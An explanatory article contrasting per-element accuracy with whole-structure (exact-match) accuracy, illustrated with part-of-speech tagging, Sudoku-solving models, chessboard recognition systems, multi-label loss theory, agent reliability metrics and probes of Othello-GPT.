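# Accuracy on Parts and Accuracy on Wholes in AI Interpretability and Evaluation

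## What is the difference between getting the parts right and getting the whole right?

Researchers can score an AI system's answer by the share of its parts that are right, or they can count the answer as right only if every part is. This choice comes up in evaluation, which measures what a system can do, and in interpretability, which studies how a system works inside. The two scores often differ widely, so a reader who sees only one of them can badly misjudge a system or an explanation of it.

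Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on, is a simple case. *Feature-Rich Part-of-Speech Tagging with a Cyclic Dependency Network* (Toutanova, Klein and colleagues, 2003) describes a tagger that correctly labeled 97.24% of the words and punctuation marks in a test set from the Wall Street Journal, but got 56.34% of the sentences entirely right. The test set had 129,654 words and marks in 5,462 sentences, so the tagger made about 3,600 mistakes. These were spread over about 2,400 sentences, an average of about 1.5 mistakes in each sentence that had any.

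A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. If a tagger gets each word right with probability 0.97 and its mistakes are independent, it gets 20 words in a row right with probability 0.97^20, or about 54%. The match is partly luck, because the test sentences average nearly 24 words and punctuation marks, and 0.9724 raised to that power is about 51%. The real tagger scored about five points higher than that. Its mistakes may cluster in the same sentences, or the difference may come only from the short sentences, which are easier to tag without a mistake.

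Models with the same word accuracy can also differ in sentence accuracy. Toutanova and colleagues had two models that both tagged 96.57% of words correctly on their development set. The one that used the tags on either side of each word got 49.50% of sentences right, and the one that used only the word and its two neighbours got 48.27%. A third model got slightly fewer words right than either (96.55%) but more sentences right than the second (49.30%). These gaps are small, about 70 sentences at most, but they are much larger on other tasks.

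### Elements and whole structures

An *element* is one separately scored part of an object, such as a word's tag in a tagged sentence. The *whole structure* is the complete object, such as the tagged sentence. Each element gets a score c, which is 1 if the element is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an object with m elements, the element score is the fraction that are correct, (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)/m. The whole-structure score is the product c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, which is 1 if every element is correct and 0 otherwise. *Element accuracy* is the average element score over all objects, and *whole-structure accuracy*, or exact match, is the average whole-structure score.

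Both scores have older names in multi-label classification, where a program attaches several labels to one item. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) notes that the first is called the Hamming score and the second is called exact match or subset accuracy. However, these names don't reliably show whether a score measures accuracy on parts or on wholes. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) define accuracy as an "exact-match rate", but their models label one word or expression at a time, so this rate is an element accuracy for anyone who needs a whole sentence tagged.

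What counts as a part or a whole depends on the evaluator's choice. A word is usually a part in English tagging, but it is the whole in *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026), where models had to give 14 grammatical properties for each word, such as gender, number and case. GPT-5.2, given no examples, got 89.9% of the properties right on average, and Llama 4, given ten worked examples in its prompt, got 90.1%. But GPT-5.2 got all 14 properties right for 39.7% of words, compared with 57.4% for Llama 4.

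Sudoku answers can be scored at even more levels. *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 100 six-by-six puzzles and scored the same answers at each level. The model got 83.53% of cells right, 67.50% of rows, 67.00% of columns, 66.83% of boxes and 59% of complete grids. If errors in different cells were independent, it would have got only about 0.15% of grids right (0.8353^36). The wrong cells were all in the 41 failed grids, an average of about 14 per grid. The model mostly either solved a puzzle or got many cells wrong, whereas the English tagger's mistakes were spread thinly.

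Accuracy also depends on which cells are counted. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) reports accuracy only on cells that start blank. Most of the puzzles that Maiya and colleagues generated start with 9 to 11 digits filled in. A program that copied ten such digits and filled the other 26 cells at random would get about 40% of all cells right, and about 17% of the blank ones.

### Three averages

A percentage in a results table may be an average over elements, over objects, or over repeated attempts at the same object.

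An average over elements depends on how much weight each element gets. Toutanova and colleagues pooled every word in the test set, so long sentences counted for more than short ones. Averaging within each sentence first would give the sentences equal weight. Tichý and colleagues report macro F1 alongside accuracy to give rare labels as much weight as common ones. Macro F1 averages a separate score for each label. In one of their tasks, models had to give the dictionary headword for each word in a set of Old English homilies. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reached an accuracy of 98.74% but a macro F1 of 92.70%, which suggests that it did worse on rare headwords than on common ones.

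An average over objects, meaning the share of sentences, grids or tasks that come out right, doesn't show whether a system would succeed on the same task every time. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions) with an average success rate of 50% might always solve half its tasks and never solve the rest. Or it might have an even chance on every task, in which case it would almost never solve any given task 20 times in a row.

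Telling these cases apart requires repeated attempts at each task. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, defines the usual measures. Its average score is the mean score over the attempts at each task, averaged across tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent passes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it passes on all k. Pass@k can be much higher than pass^k. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once and 17.60% every time.

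The pass^k metric requires a system to pass all k attempts at a task, but it doesn't define what counts as passing a single attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) uses the strictest combination, requiring every decision in a task to be correct on all three attempts.

### Terms from interpretability

The same distinction applies to claims about what happens inside a model, and those claims rely on a handful of technical terms.

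A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. (In tagging, a token is a whole word or a punctuation mark.) As the model processes tokens, each layer of its network computes long lists of numbers called *activations*.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. In *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models*, Bai, Izermine and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a model that solves mazes in eight steps. At each step they trained a decoder to predict, from the maze and the model's intermediate state, whether each cell lay on the solution path. They scored it by F1, which is high only if the decoder finds most of the path cells and wrongly marks few others. F1 was 0.38 at the start, when the state was pure noise. By the fourth step it was 0.81, against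 0.59 for a decoder that saw only the model's top choice at each position, so the state held information about the path that the top choices had lost. But F1 here is an element score, because it pools cells from all the test mazes, and it doesn't show how often the decoder could recover a complete path.

A *feature* is a direction or unit inside a model that researchers take to stand for one concept. (Grammatical features, like those in the Arabic study, are something else.) A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. *Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit, or a simpler model used in place of the original, reproduces the original's behaviour.

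| Subject | Element | Whole structure |
|---|---|---|
| English tagging | Tag of one word | Sentence |
| Arabic grammar | One grammatical property | Word |
| Sudoku | Cell | Grid |
| Probes on board games | Square | Board |
| Features | One feature | Account of the model |
| Circuits | One connection between components (an edge) | Circuit |
| Agents | Step or instruction | Task |

### What each score is good for

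Element scores give partial credit. In the Sudoku study by Maiya and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B filled 39.65% of cells correctly and Gemma-2-9B filled 50.12%, over 2,293 puzzles, but Llama completed no grids and Gemma completed only one. Counting only complete grids would make the two models look nearly the same. It would also hide any gradual improvement in models that can't yet complete a grid, which is one reason some researchers doubt reports of sudden abilities. In *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions*, Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues (2020) likewise criticize all-or-nothing scoring because it barely separates an almost correct answer from a completely wrong one.

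Part scores are also less noisy, because a test set contains many more elements than objects. If we treat each item as an independent draw, the English tagger's sentence score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 0.7 percentage points, and its word score has one of under 0.05. Toutanova and colleagues count the wider spread of sentence scores as an advantage, and it does offset some of this noise. On the development set, going from a tagger that ignores context to their best one added 3.5 points to the word score and 28.6 points to the sentence score. The sentence score therefore rose about eight times as much, but its standard error is about fifteen times as large. If mistakes tend to cluster in the same sentences, the word score is noisier than this estimate suggests, and its advantage is somewhat smaller.

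Scores on individual parts can help locate a fault. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) describes a model that filled 94.23% of Sudoku cells correctly. When the researchers told it which cells were easy to fill next, the figure rose to 99.02%. This suggests that most of its errors came from choosing the next cell rather than working out the digit. Counting only solved grids would not have separated these two skills.

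An element score is a poor measure of how hard the task was. The tagger that ignored context still got 93.69% of words right, since many English words have only one likely tag, but it got just 26.74% of sentences right. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which each item has only a few relevant labels out of many. A program that marks every label irrelevant will then usually do well on the Hamming score, and is often difficult to beat.

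Whole-structure accuracy better indicates whether someone can use the result. A Sudoku grid with one wrong digit is not a solution, so Bai and colleagues rank their models by complete solutions and keep cell accuracy for experiments on how the models work. The case is less clear for tagging. Toutanova and colleagues argue that a single common error, such as tagging a noun as a verb, can cause the next program in the chain to process the entire sentence incorrectly. They also concede that some tag errors matter much more than others, and exact match treats them all alike. A search engine that indexes nouns could still be useful even if many sentences failed exact match.

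Exact match also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key. When Tichý and colleagues checked the human labels for one of their tasks, they found that 2 of the 318 were wrong and 15 were arguably ambiguous. If 1% of the reference tags in a newspaper test set were wrong, and the errors fell at random, a perfect tagger would lose 1% on the word score but appear to fail on about a fifth of 24-word sentences.

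Some scores fall between accuracy on parts and accuracy on the whole, such as the number of correct rows in a Sudoku. Hüllermeier and colleagues construct a family of measures that runs from the Hamming score to exact match. A single setting controls how much credit goes to getting several labels right together.

The choice of score can change which answer is best, as they show with an example of three yes-or-no labels. Suppose the truth is three noes with probability 25%, each of the three patterns with exactly two yeses with probability 20%, and three yeses with probability 15%. Each label then has a 55% chance of being yes. To get the most labels right on average, a program should answer yes three times, which gets the whole pattern right 15% of the time. Answering no three times lowers the expected share of correct labels from 55% to 45% but raises the chance of a fully correct answer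 to 25%.

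## How far does accuracy on the parts determine accuracy on the whole?

Accuracy on the parts limits accuracy on the whole, but the limits are often wide. A system that reads each of the 64 squares of a chessboard correctly 99% of the time could get as few as 36% of boards entirely right, or as many as 99%, depending on how often its errors occur on the same boards.

### The product and its limits

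Take an object with m elements, and let pᵢ be the probability that element i is correct. The chain rule of probability gives the chance W that all of them are correct:

W = P(1 correct) × P(2 correct, given 1 correct) × … × P(m correct, given all earlier ones correct)

This holds for any system, with the elements in any order. However, the usual element scores measure how often each element is right over all objects, which may differ from the conditional probability that it is right when the earlier elements are also right. If errors are independent, the two are equal and the chain rule reduces to the *independence prediction*, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ. When every element has the same accuracy p, this is pᵐ.

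*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that multiplying the success rates of the steps can give the wrong success rate for the task, using an example in which two steps both depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 1/4. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. In both cases, an agent that gave each step a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated on the steps, meaning that its stated confidence would match its success rate, but multiplying those numbers would give the wrong answer for the task.

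Some limits hold however the errors depend on each other. The whole can't be right more often than its weakest element, so W is at most the lowest pᵢ. Each element can spoil at most a share 1 − pᵢ of the objects, so W is at least 1 minus the sum of the element error rates, or zero if that is negative:

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ W ≤ min pᵢ

W reaches its upper limit when the weakest element is wrong in every object that contains an error. If the lower limit is above zero, W reaches it when no object contains more than one error. For 64 squares at 99% accuracy each, the lower limit is 36% and the upper limit is 99%, as given above, and W would be 52.6% if errors were independent.

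When errors are rare, the independence prediction is just above the lower limit. At 99.9% accuracy per square, the limits on whole-board accuracy are 93.6% and 99.9%, and the independence prediction is 93.8%. Spreading the errors more evenly than chance could lower whole-board accuracy by only 0.2 points, but clustering them could raise it by about six. The lower limit soon stops being useful as errors become more common. For 81 elements, it is zero once element accuracy falls below about 98.8%.

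In *Regret Analysis for Performance Metrics in Multi-Label Classification*, Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues prove similar upper and lower limits for averages. The share of wrong labels is at most the share of objects with any error, and at least that share divided by m, the number of labels per object. They add that, roughly speaking, stronger dependence between labels moves the label error rate towards the object error rate.

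The two averages together also determine the average number of errors in a failed object. If p is the mean element accuracy, an object has m(1 − p) errors on average. Only a share 1 − W of objects contain any errors, so each of those has m(1 − p)/(1 − W) errors on average. In the 99% example, a failed board has 1.35 wrong squares on average if errors are independent, and all 64 squares are wrong if W is at its upper limit.

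### Two models of correlated errors

The simplest model of correlated errors has a *common cause*. With probability c, a single fault makes every element fail, and otherwise errors are independent. If each element has accuracy q when the fault is absent, then p = (1 − c)q and

W = (1 − c)qᵐ = pᵐ / (1 − c)ᵐ⁻¹

If p stays fixed, W rises with c, because the common cause accounts for more of the errors and leaves fewer to affect other objects. In the 99% example, if a fault on 0.5% of boards accounts for half of all wrong squares, W is 72.1% instead of 52.6%. If a fault on 1% of boards accounts for all the wrong squares, W is 99%.

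The *beta-binomial* model lets objects vary by degrees. Each object draws its own accuracy P from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its elements are then right or wrong independently, each with probability P of being right. The mean accuracy is α/(α + β), and the correlation between any two errors in the same object is 1/(α + β + 1). Whole-structure accuracy is the average of Pᵐ, which works out to

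W = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)

By the chain rule, each factor is the probability that the next element is right, given that all the earlier ones were. The factors rise because a run of correct elements makes the object more likely to be an easy one. With 64 squares, each with 99% accuracy, a correlation of 0.01 raises W from 52.6% to 60.8%, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 82.4%.

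Element accuracy and this correlation together don't determine W. In the common-cause example with a fault on 0.5% of boards, the correlation between any two errors is about 0.5, and 72% of boards are perfect. A beta-binomial model with the same accuracy and correlation gives 95% perfect boards, because it concentrates nearly all the errors in a few boards, while the common-cause model scatters half of them over boards that are otherwise correct.

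Ignoring the correlation can be worse than choosing the wrong model of it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates how often a language model misjudges answers, using repeated judgments of the same answer and no human labels. A plain binomial model treats the repeats as independent, so it counts a judge's agreement with itself as evidence of accuracy. Compared with human labels, it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31. The beta-binomial model underestimated it in 26 of the 42, and its median error was 0.13.

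### Hard objects and hard elements

Errors can also cluster because some objects are harder than others. Suppose a system works on objects with 20 elements each. It gets every element right in the easy half of the objects, and each element right 90% of the time, independently, in the hard half. Its element accuracy is 95%. If it got every element right with that probability, independently, W would be 0.95^20, or 35.8%. But it gets all the easy objects and 12.2% of the hard ones entirely right, so W is 56.1%.

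This kind of *heterogeneity* can never make W lower than pᵐ. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function (one that curves upwards) is at least the function of the average. Pᵐ is convex in P, so its average is at least the mean accuracy raised to the power m. Differences in length, like those between the English tagger's sentences, have a similar effect.

Heterogeneity between elements instead lowers W. If every object has ten easy elements with 100% accuracy and ten hard ones with 90%, W is 0.9^10, or 34.9%, slightly below the 35.8% given by 0.95^20. The product of m unequal accuracies is always less than their mean raised to the power m, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The difference is usually small when every element is fairly accurate, but one weak element can make it large. If nine elements are always right and a tenth is right half the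 time, the mean is 95% and 0.95^10 is 59.9%, but W is only 50%.

Under these rules, raising the mean element accuracy to the power m gives the highest W that independent errors could produce, even when the accuracies of the separate elements are missing. If the observed W is clearly higher than this limit, errors must be clustering in some objects. In the Arabic results from the previous section, independent errors would give GPT-5.2 at most 22.5% of words fully right and Llama 4 at most 23.2%, but they got 39.7% and 57.4%. A W below the limit is harder to interpret, because it could come from a few elements with low accuracy or from errors that tend to fall in different objects.

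The test doesn't show why the errors cluster, because hard objects and occasional faults can produce the same two averages. Telling these causes apart requires repeated attempts at the same objects or an independent measure of difficulty.

### Two systems that read chessboards

*Chess Position Recognition using Faster R-CNN* (Govind and Arandjelović, 2026) describes a system that identifies what is on each square of a chessboard from a picture. The paper compares it with Chesscog, an earlier system described in *Determining Chess Game State From an Image* (Wölflein and Arandjelović, 2021). Each system's test set had 342 computer-rendered boards from the same collection.

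| | Newer system | Chesscog |
|---|---|---|
| Squares right | 99.57% | 99.77% |
| Perfect boards predicted by independence | 75.9% | 86.3% |
| Perfect boards found | 76.61% | 93.86% |
| Boards with at most one wrong square | 96.49% | 99.71% |

The newer system's errors look independent. It got 262 boards perfect, where independence predicts about 260, and chance alone would typically move that number by about eight. Its rounded figures imply 95 wrong squares in total, with 68 boards having one wrong square and 12 having more than one. Independence predicts about 72 and 11.

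Many of these errors probably have the same cause. Govind and Arandjelović found that the system often mistakes the head of a king, queen or bishop for a pawn and adds a pawn that isn't there. But a weakness can recur across boards without causing several errors on the same board, and this one seems usually to affect a single square.

Chesscog's errors are distributed differently, with most of the wrong squares apparently on one board. Its figures imply 21 imperfect boards, 20 of them with exactly one wrong square. The square error rate of 0.23% means 50 or 51 wrong squares in total, so the remaining board must have had 30 or 31. This is an inference from rounded percentages, but other results from Wölflein and Arandjelović support it. Chesscog first finds the corners of the board, then decides which squares are occupied, and then identifies the pieces. It found the corners on 99.71% of the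 test boards, which is all but one. When the corners are wrong, the later steps process the wrong parts of the picture, which could explain the board with 30 or 31 errors. The piece classifier made three errors, and the accuracy of the occupancy classifier implies 17 or 18 more, which roughly accounts for the 20 isolated mistakes.

The misplaced corners are a common cause, but a milder one than in the simple model, since about half the squares on the bad board were still correct. If one board in 342 has this fault and the other 20 errors fall independently on the rest, the predicted share of perfect boards is 94.0%, very close to the 93.86% found. The dependence in Chesscog's errors therefore seems to come almost entirely from one board.

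One board is weak evidence, but Chesscog's results on its 4,400 training boards show the same pattern. Chesscog got 99.58% of the squares right, almost exactly the newer system's test score, but it got every square right on 94.77% of the boards, compared with 76.61% for the newer system. About 38 of Chesscog's boards had more than one wrong square, and those boards averaged about 26 wrong squares each. Systems often do better on data they trained on, but that alone would not explain why two systems with nearly equal accuracy on squares differ so much in accuracy on whole boards.

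On the test boards, Chesscog made about half as many square errors as the newer system and failed about a quarter as many boards. Anyone who compared only the square scores would underestimate its advantage in producing usable positions. (The comparison isn't quite even, because Chesscog receives the orientation of the board as an input and the newer system has to work it out.)

Wölflein and Arandjelović also tested Chesscog on 27 photographs of a real chess set, after adapting it with two pictures of the starting position. It made three mistakes, each on a different board, so it got 88.9% of the boards completely right, the lowest share possible with three mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the expected share would be 89.5%, only 0.6 percentage points higher.

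### A Sudoku solver close to the upper limit

Other systems are much further from independence. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to solve Sudoku puzzles, mainly so they could study its internal workings with probes. On 150,000 puzzles that it had not trained on, it got 98.4% of cells and 97.5% of grids right. With that cell accuracy, only about 27% of grids would be right if errors were independent across all 81 cells, and at most 98.4% could be right under any pattern of errors.

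The 27% figure depends on which cells are averaged, and Kniazev and Fijalkow don't specify whether their cell accuracy includes the digits given in the puzzle. Their training method follows *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, which measures cell accuracy only on the blank cells, and each puzzle has at least 50 of those. If errors were independent, 98.4% accuracy on 50 blank cells would mean solving about 45% of grids, and more blank cells would lower that figure. Under either definition, the model solves more than twice the predicted share of grids.

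If 1.6% of cells are wrong and all of them lie in the 2.5% of grids that the model failed, then it got nearly two thirds of the counted cells in those grids wrong. Part of the reason may be that each row must contain every digit once, so a solver that obeyed the rules could never get exactly one cell wrong. Unfinished solutions may also contribute, because Kniazev and Fijalkow cut their training examples off at 250 tokens and 0.9% of puzzles need more.

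Another possible reason is that the model fills in cells one after another and reads its own earlier entries. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* reports that a mistake makes further mistakes on the same puzzle more likely. Its model got 94.23% of blank cells right and solved 87.18% of puzzles. If errors were independent, a model with that cell accuracy would solve only about 5% of puzzles with 50 blank cells. By the chain rule, the chance of solving a puzzle is the product of each cell's accuracy given that all earlier cells are right. That conditional accuracy must average about 99.7% for the model to solve 87.18% of puzzles with 50 blanks, or slightly more if there are more blanks. Errors after the first lower the cell score but not the puzzle score, because the puzzle is already wrong.

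Errors will also cluster when a test set mixes easy and hard puzzles, even if a mistake in one cell never causes a mistake in another. That model was trained and tested only on puzzles that a program could solve with seven standard human strategies. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) lists its success rate on an unfiltered collection as 67.16%, 20 points lower. The published averages can't show how much of the clustering comes from differences in difficulty and how much comes from mistakes that lead to other mistakes.

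The same source also describes a model that can undo its mistakes. When the basic rules give no answer, it guesses a digit, then goes back and tries another if the guess leads to a contradiction. The researchers scored the last digit it assigned to each cell, so a wrong guess it later corrected did not lower its score. It solved 98.9% of the unfiltered puzzles. For a system like this, the accuracy of the individual steps may be a poor guide even to the accuracy of the final cells.

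### The best answer depends on the score

The conflict between the two scores can be sharper than in the three-label example at the end of the previous section. Suppose the patterns 110, 101 and 011, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, are equally likely. Guessing 111 gets two thirds of the labels right on average, but never all three at once. Guessing 110 gets all three right a third of the time, even though its average is lower, at five ninths.

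According to Dembczyński and colleagues, a program minimizes *Hamming loss*, the share of labels that are wrong, by choosing the most probable value for each label separately. To minimize *subset 0/1 loss*, the share of items that fail exact match, it should choose the most probable complete pattern of labels. This requires knowing how the labels go together, not just their separate probabilities. The two rules give the same answer if the labels are independent for the item in question, or if one pattern has a probability of at least 50%.

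Guessing the most likely value of each label, rather than the most likely pattern of labels, can greatly reduce the chance of getting the whole pattern right. Suppose an item has two labels, and the patterns 10 and 01 each have a probability of 49%, while 11 has 2%. Guessing 11 gets 51% of labels right on average and the whole pattern right 2% of the time. Guessing 10 gets 50% of labels right on average and the whole pattern right 49% of the time. Guessing 11 therefore gains one point of label accuracy but loses 47 points of exact match. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that this loss is always below 50 points but can come arbitrarily close to 50.

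The loss in the other direction can be even larger. With more than three labels, guessing the most likely whole pattern can reduce label accuracy by almost (m − 2)/(m + 2), where m is the number of labels. For ten labels, that is two thirds. The loss comes close to this when 12 patterns are almost equally likely: ten noes, ten yeses, and the ten patterns with nine yeses and one no. If ten noes is very slightly more likely than the others, it is the best guess for exact match. It is entirely right about one time in 12, hardly more often than ten yeses, but it gets only a sixth of the labels right on average, compared with five sixths for ten yeses.

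A program designed to find the most probable pattern of labels can miss it by choosing one label at a time. *Bayes Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains* (Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier, 2010) gives an example in which the pattern 001 has a probability of 40%, 110 has 35% and 101 has 25%. The first label is 1 with probability 60%, so a program that takes the more likely value at each step starts with 1 and ends at 110, although 001 is more probable. A language model that always writes the most likely next token can miss the most probable sequence in the same way.

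Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several of the most probable partial answers at each step. In the three-label example, keeping two is enough to find 001. For the Sudoku model in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, keeping three partial solutions raised the share of puzzles solved from 87.18% to 91.36%, and keeping five raised it to 94.21%.

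The theory assumes that a program has the true probabilities, but trained programs have to estimate them. Wu and Zhu pointed out in 2020 that when there are few labels, methods that optimize Hamming loss often do as well on exact match as methods that optimize it directly, and sometimes better. Researchers therefore can't assume that training for exact match will produce the best exact-match score. This finding is consistent with the examples above, which are built to make the two goals conflict.

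The choice of score can also change which kind of model looks efficient. Most language models write one token at a time, but a diffusion language model can fill in several at each step. In *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) analyze a common type of diffusion model. They prove that the number of steps needed for nearly optimal perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text token by token, doesn't grow with the length of the text. But if the goal is a sequence with no errors, such as a correct chain of reasoning, the number of steps must grow in proportion to length, and the speed advantage disappears. Tokens chosen in the same step can each be likely without fitting together, a difficulty similar to the one with 111 above.

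### Fewer failures, but larger ones

For a fixed element accuracy, positive correlation between errors usually makes a perfect object more likely. This is always true with two elements, because W equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of their errors, which measures how much the errors tend to occur together. It is also true for any number of elements in the common-cause model, and whenever the correlation arises only because some objects are harder than others.

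*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes reliability measures for agents on long tasks, reaches the opposite conclusion in an appendix. It gives a formula in which positively correlated errors push the chance of completing every step below the product of the steps' success rates. The formula is wrong for a task with two steps that each fail 10% of the time and always fail together. The task succeeds 90% of the time and the product is 81%, but the formula gives at most about 75%. An agent may still do worse on long tasks than its accuracy on short ones would suggest, for example because later steps are harder, but the cause is then lower element accuracy rather than correlation.

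With three or more elements, checking errors in pairs can miss a dependence that determines accuracy on the whole. Suppose that three elements each fail half the time, and that four outcomes are equally likely: only the first fails, only the second fails, only the third fails, or all three fail. Any two of these errors are independent of each other, and multiplying the three accuracies gives a one-in-eight chance that the whole object is correct. The actual chance is zero, because at least one element fails in every outcome.

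When correlation between errors produces more perfect objects, it also makes the failures larger. The average number of errors is fixed, so if fewer objects contain errors, those objects must contain more errors on average. With 64 squares, 99% accuracy per square and independent errors, 52.6% of boards are perfect, and about one board in a billion has ten or more wrong squares. If accuracy per square stays the same but a common cause makes every square wrong on one board in 200, the share of perfect boards rises to 72.1%.

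Jensen's inequality also applies to failures. If objects differ in difficulty, the chance that every element fails is the average of (1 − P)ᵐ, which is at least as high as independence predicts. This is harmful when one correct element would have been enough, as with redundant safety checks. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a case in which three copies of the same language model each judged a teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In a statistical model where the chance of an error depended only on the teammate's difficulty and the language model's overall accuracy, all three copies were wrong together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as independence would predict.

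## What does a probe's accuracy on single squares show about a model's picture of the whole board?

High accuracy on single squares can show that a model's activations hold a lot of information about a board, but it doesn't show how often they hold a complete and correct one. The best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes can read single squares from its activations with more than 99% accuracy, but no published study seems to give the percentage of boards that the probes read without a mistake.

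### Reading squares from Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player places a disc on an empty square so that it traps at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A square can change colour many times, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves requires tracking the flips.

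In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token naming a square, and the model learned to predict the next move without being given the board or the rules. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

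To test whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square. After each move they recorded the activations at one layer, a list of 512 numbers. Each probe took these numbers as input and learned to predict whether its square was black, white or empty. They measured its error rate on examples it had not trained on.

Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each label and pick the label with the largest sum, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, got as few as 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, the same nonlinear probes got about 26% wrong, so the probes weren't just computing the board on their own.

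A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes are enough if the labels change. Their probes labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and reached 99.6% accuracy. With black and white as labels, linear probes reached only about 75%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels, but "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe computes a single weighted sum, which can't reverse its output every turn.

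### Editing the board

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so both teams also edited the activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the probe classified one chosen square as a different colour, then let the model continue. If the model uses this information, its predictions should match the legal moves on the edited board.

They compared the model's top N predictions with the N moves that were legal after the edit, and counted as errors both the moves it wrongly included and those it left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case on boards that could arise in legal play and 0.06 on boards that could not. Without the edit, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the probe's direction for the new label to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors after changing a disc's colour and 0.02 after erasing one.

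These averages also limit how often the complete set of moves could have been wrong. Both lists have N moves, so every wrongly included move comes with a wrongly omitted one, and a case with any error has at least two. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the model's top N moves were exactly the legal ones in at least about 94% of cases. This is a strong result, but the whole being tested is the set of legal moves, which depends on only part of the board, and each edit changed only one square.

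### From squares to boards

In *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a linear probe with the "mine" and "yours" labels got 98.6% of Othello-GPT's squares right. If errors on different squares were independent, the probe would get about 41% of whole boards right. Without that assumption, the limits from the previous section allow anything from about 10% to 98.6%. The table gives the same calculation for other probes, including those that Li and colleagues trained on a second model, which learned from about 140,000 human games.

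| Probe | Squares right | Perfect boards if errors are independent | Range allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, nonlinear, random games | 98.3% | 33% | 0–98.3% |
| Garg, linear, random games | 98.6% | 41% | 10–98.6% |
| Nanda and colleagues, linear, random games | 99.6% | 77% | 74–99.6% |
| Li and colleagues, nonlinear, human games | 90.6% | 0.2% | 0–90.6% |

The true figures are probably above the independence predictions, because errors are likely to cluster. One move can flip several discs, so a model that missed its effect would get several squares wrong at once. Boards also get harder as the game goes on. Early boards are mostly empty, and Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer.

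An average error rate can hide a large difference between early and late boards. Suppose a probe gets 0.5% of squares wrong in the first half of each game and 2.3% in the second, which averages to 1.4%, the error rate of Garg's probe. If errors are otherwise independent, the probe gets every square right on 73% of early boards but only 23% of late ones, or 48% overall.

Some of the mistakes may also come from the probes rather than the model. Each probe picks the most likely label for its own square, so the 64 guesses together may not form the most likely board, or even a possible one.

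Nanda and colleagues came closest to measuring accuracy on whole boards. For each position, they looked for the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right. Their chart shows that the share of positions with no such layer grows towards the end of the game, but they don't give the percentages. The test is also easy to pass, since the probes only need to get the whole board right at any one of eight layers.

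They compared this with the earliest layer at which the model's top N moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. This was still true when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make each legal move possible. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the model leaves the board incomplete because it has such a rule, or relies on the rule because computing the board is difficult.

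### How much do the moves give away?

A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of the board someone could guess from simple facts about the moves. Garg calls this the *floor*, and estimates it by training predictors on such facts without using Othello-GPT. A predictor given only the move number and the square's position got 62% of squares right. One that was also given who had placed a disc on the square, and how long ago, got about 80%. Its inputs left out flips, so they described the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

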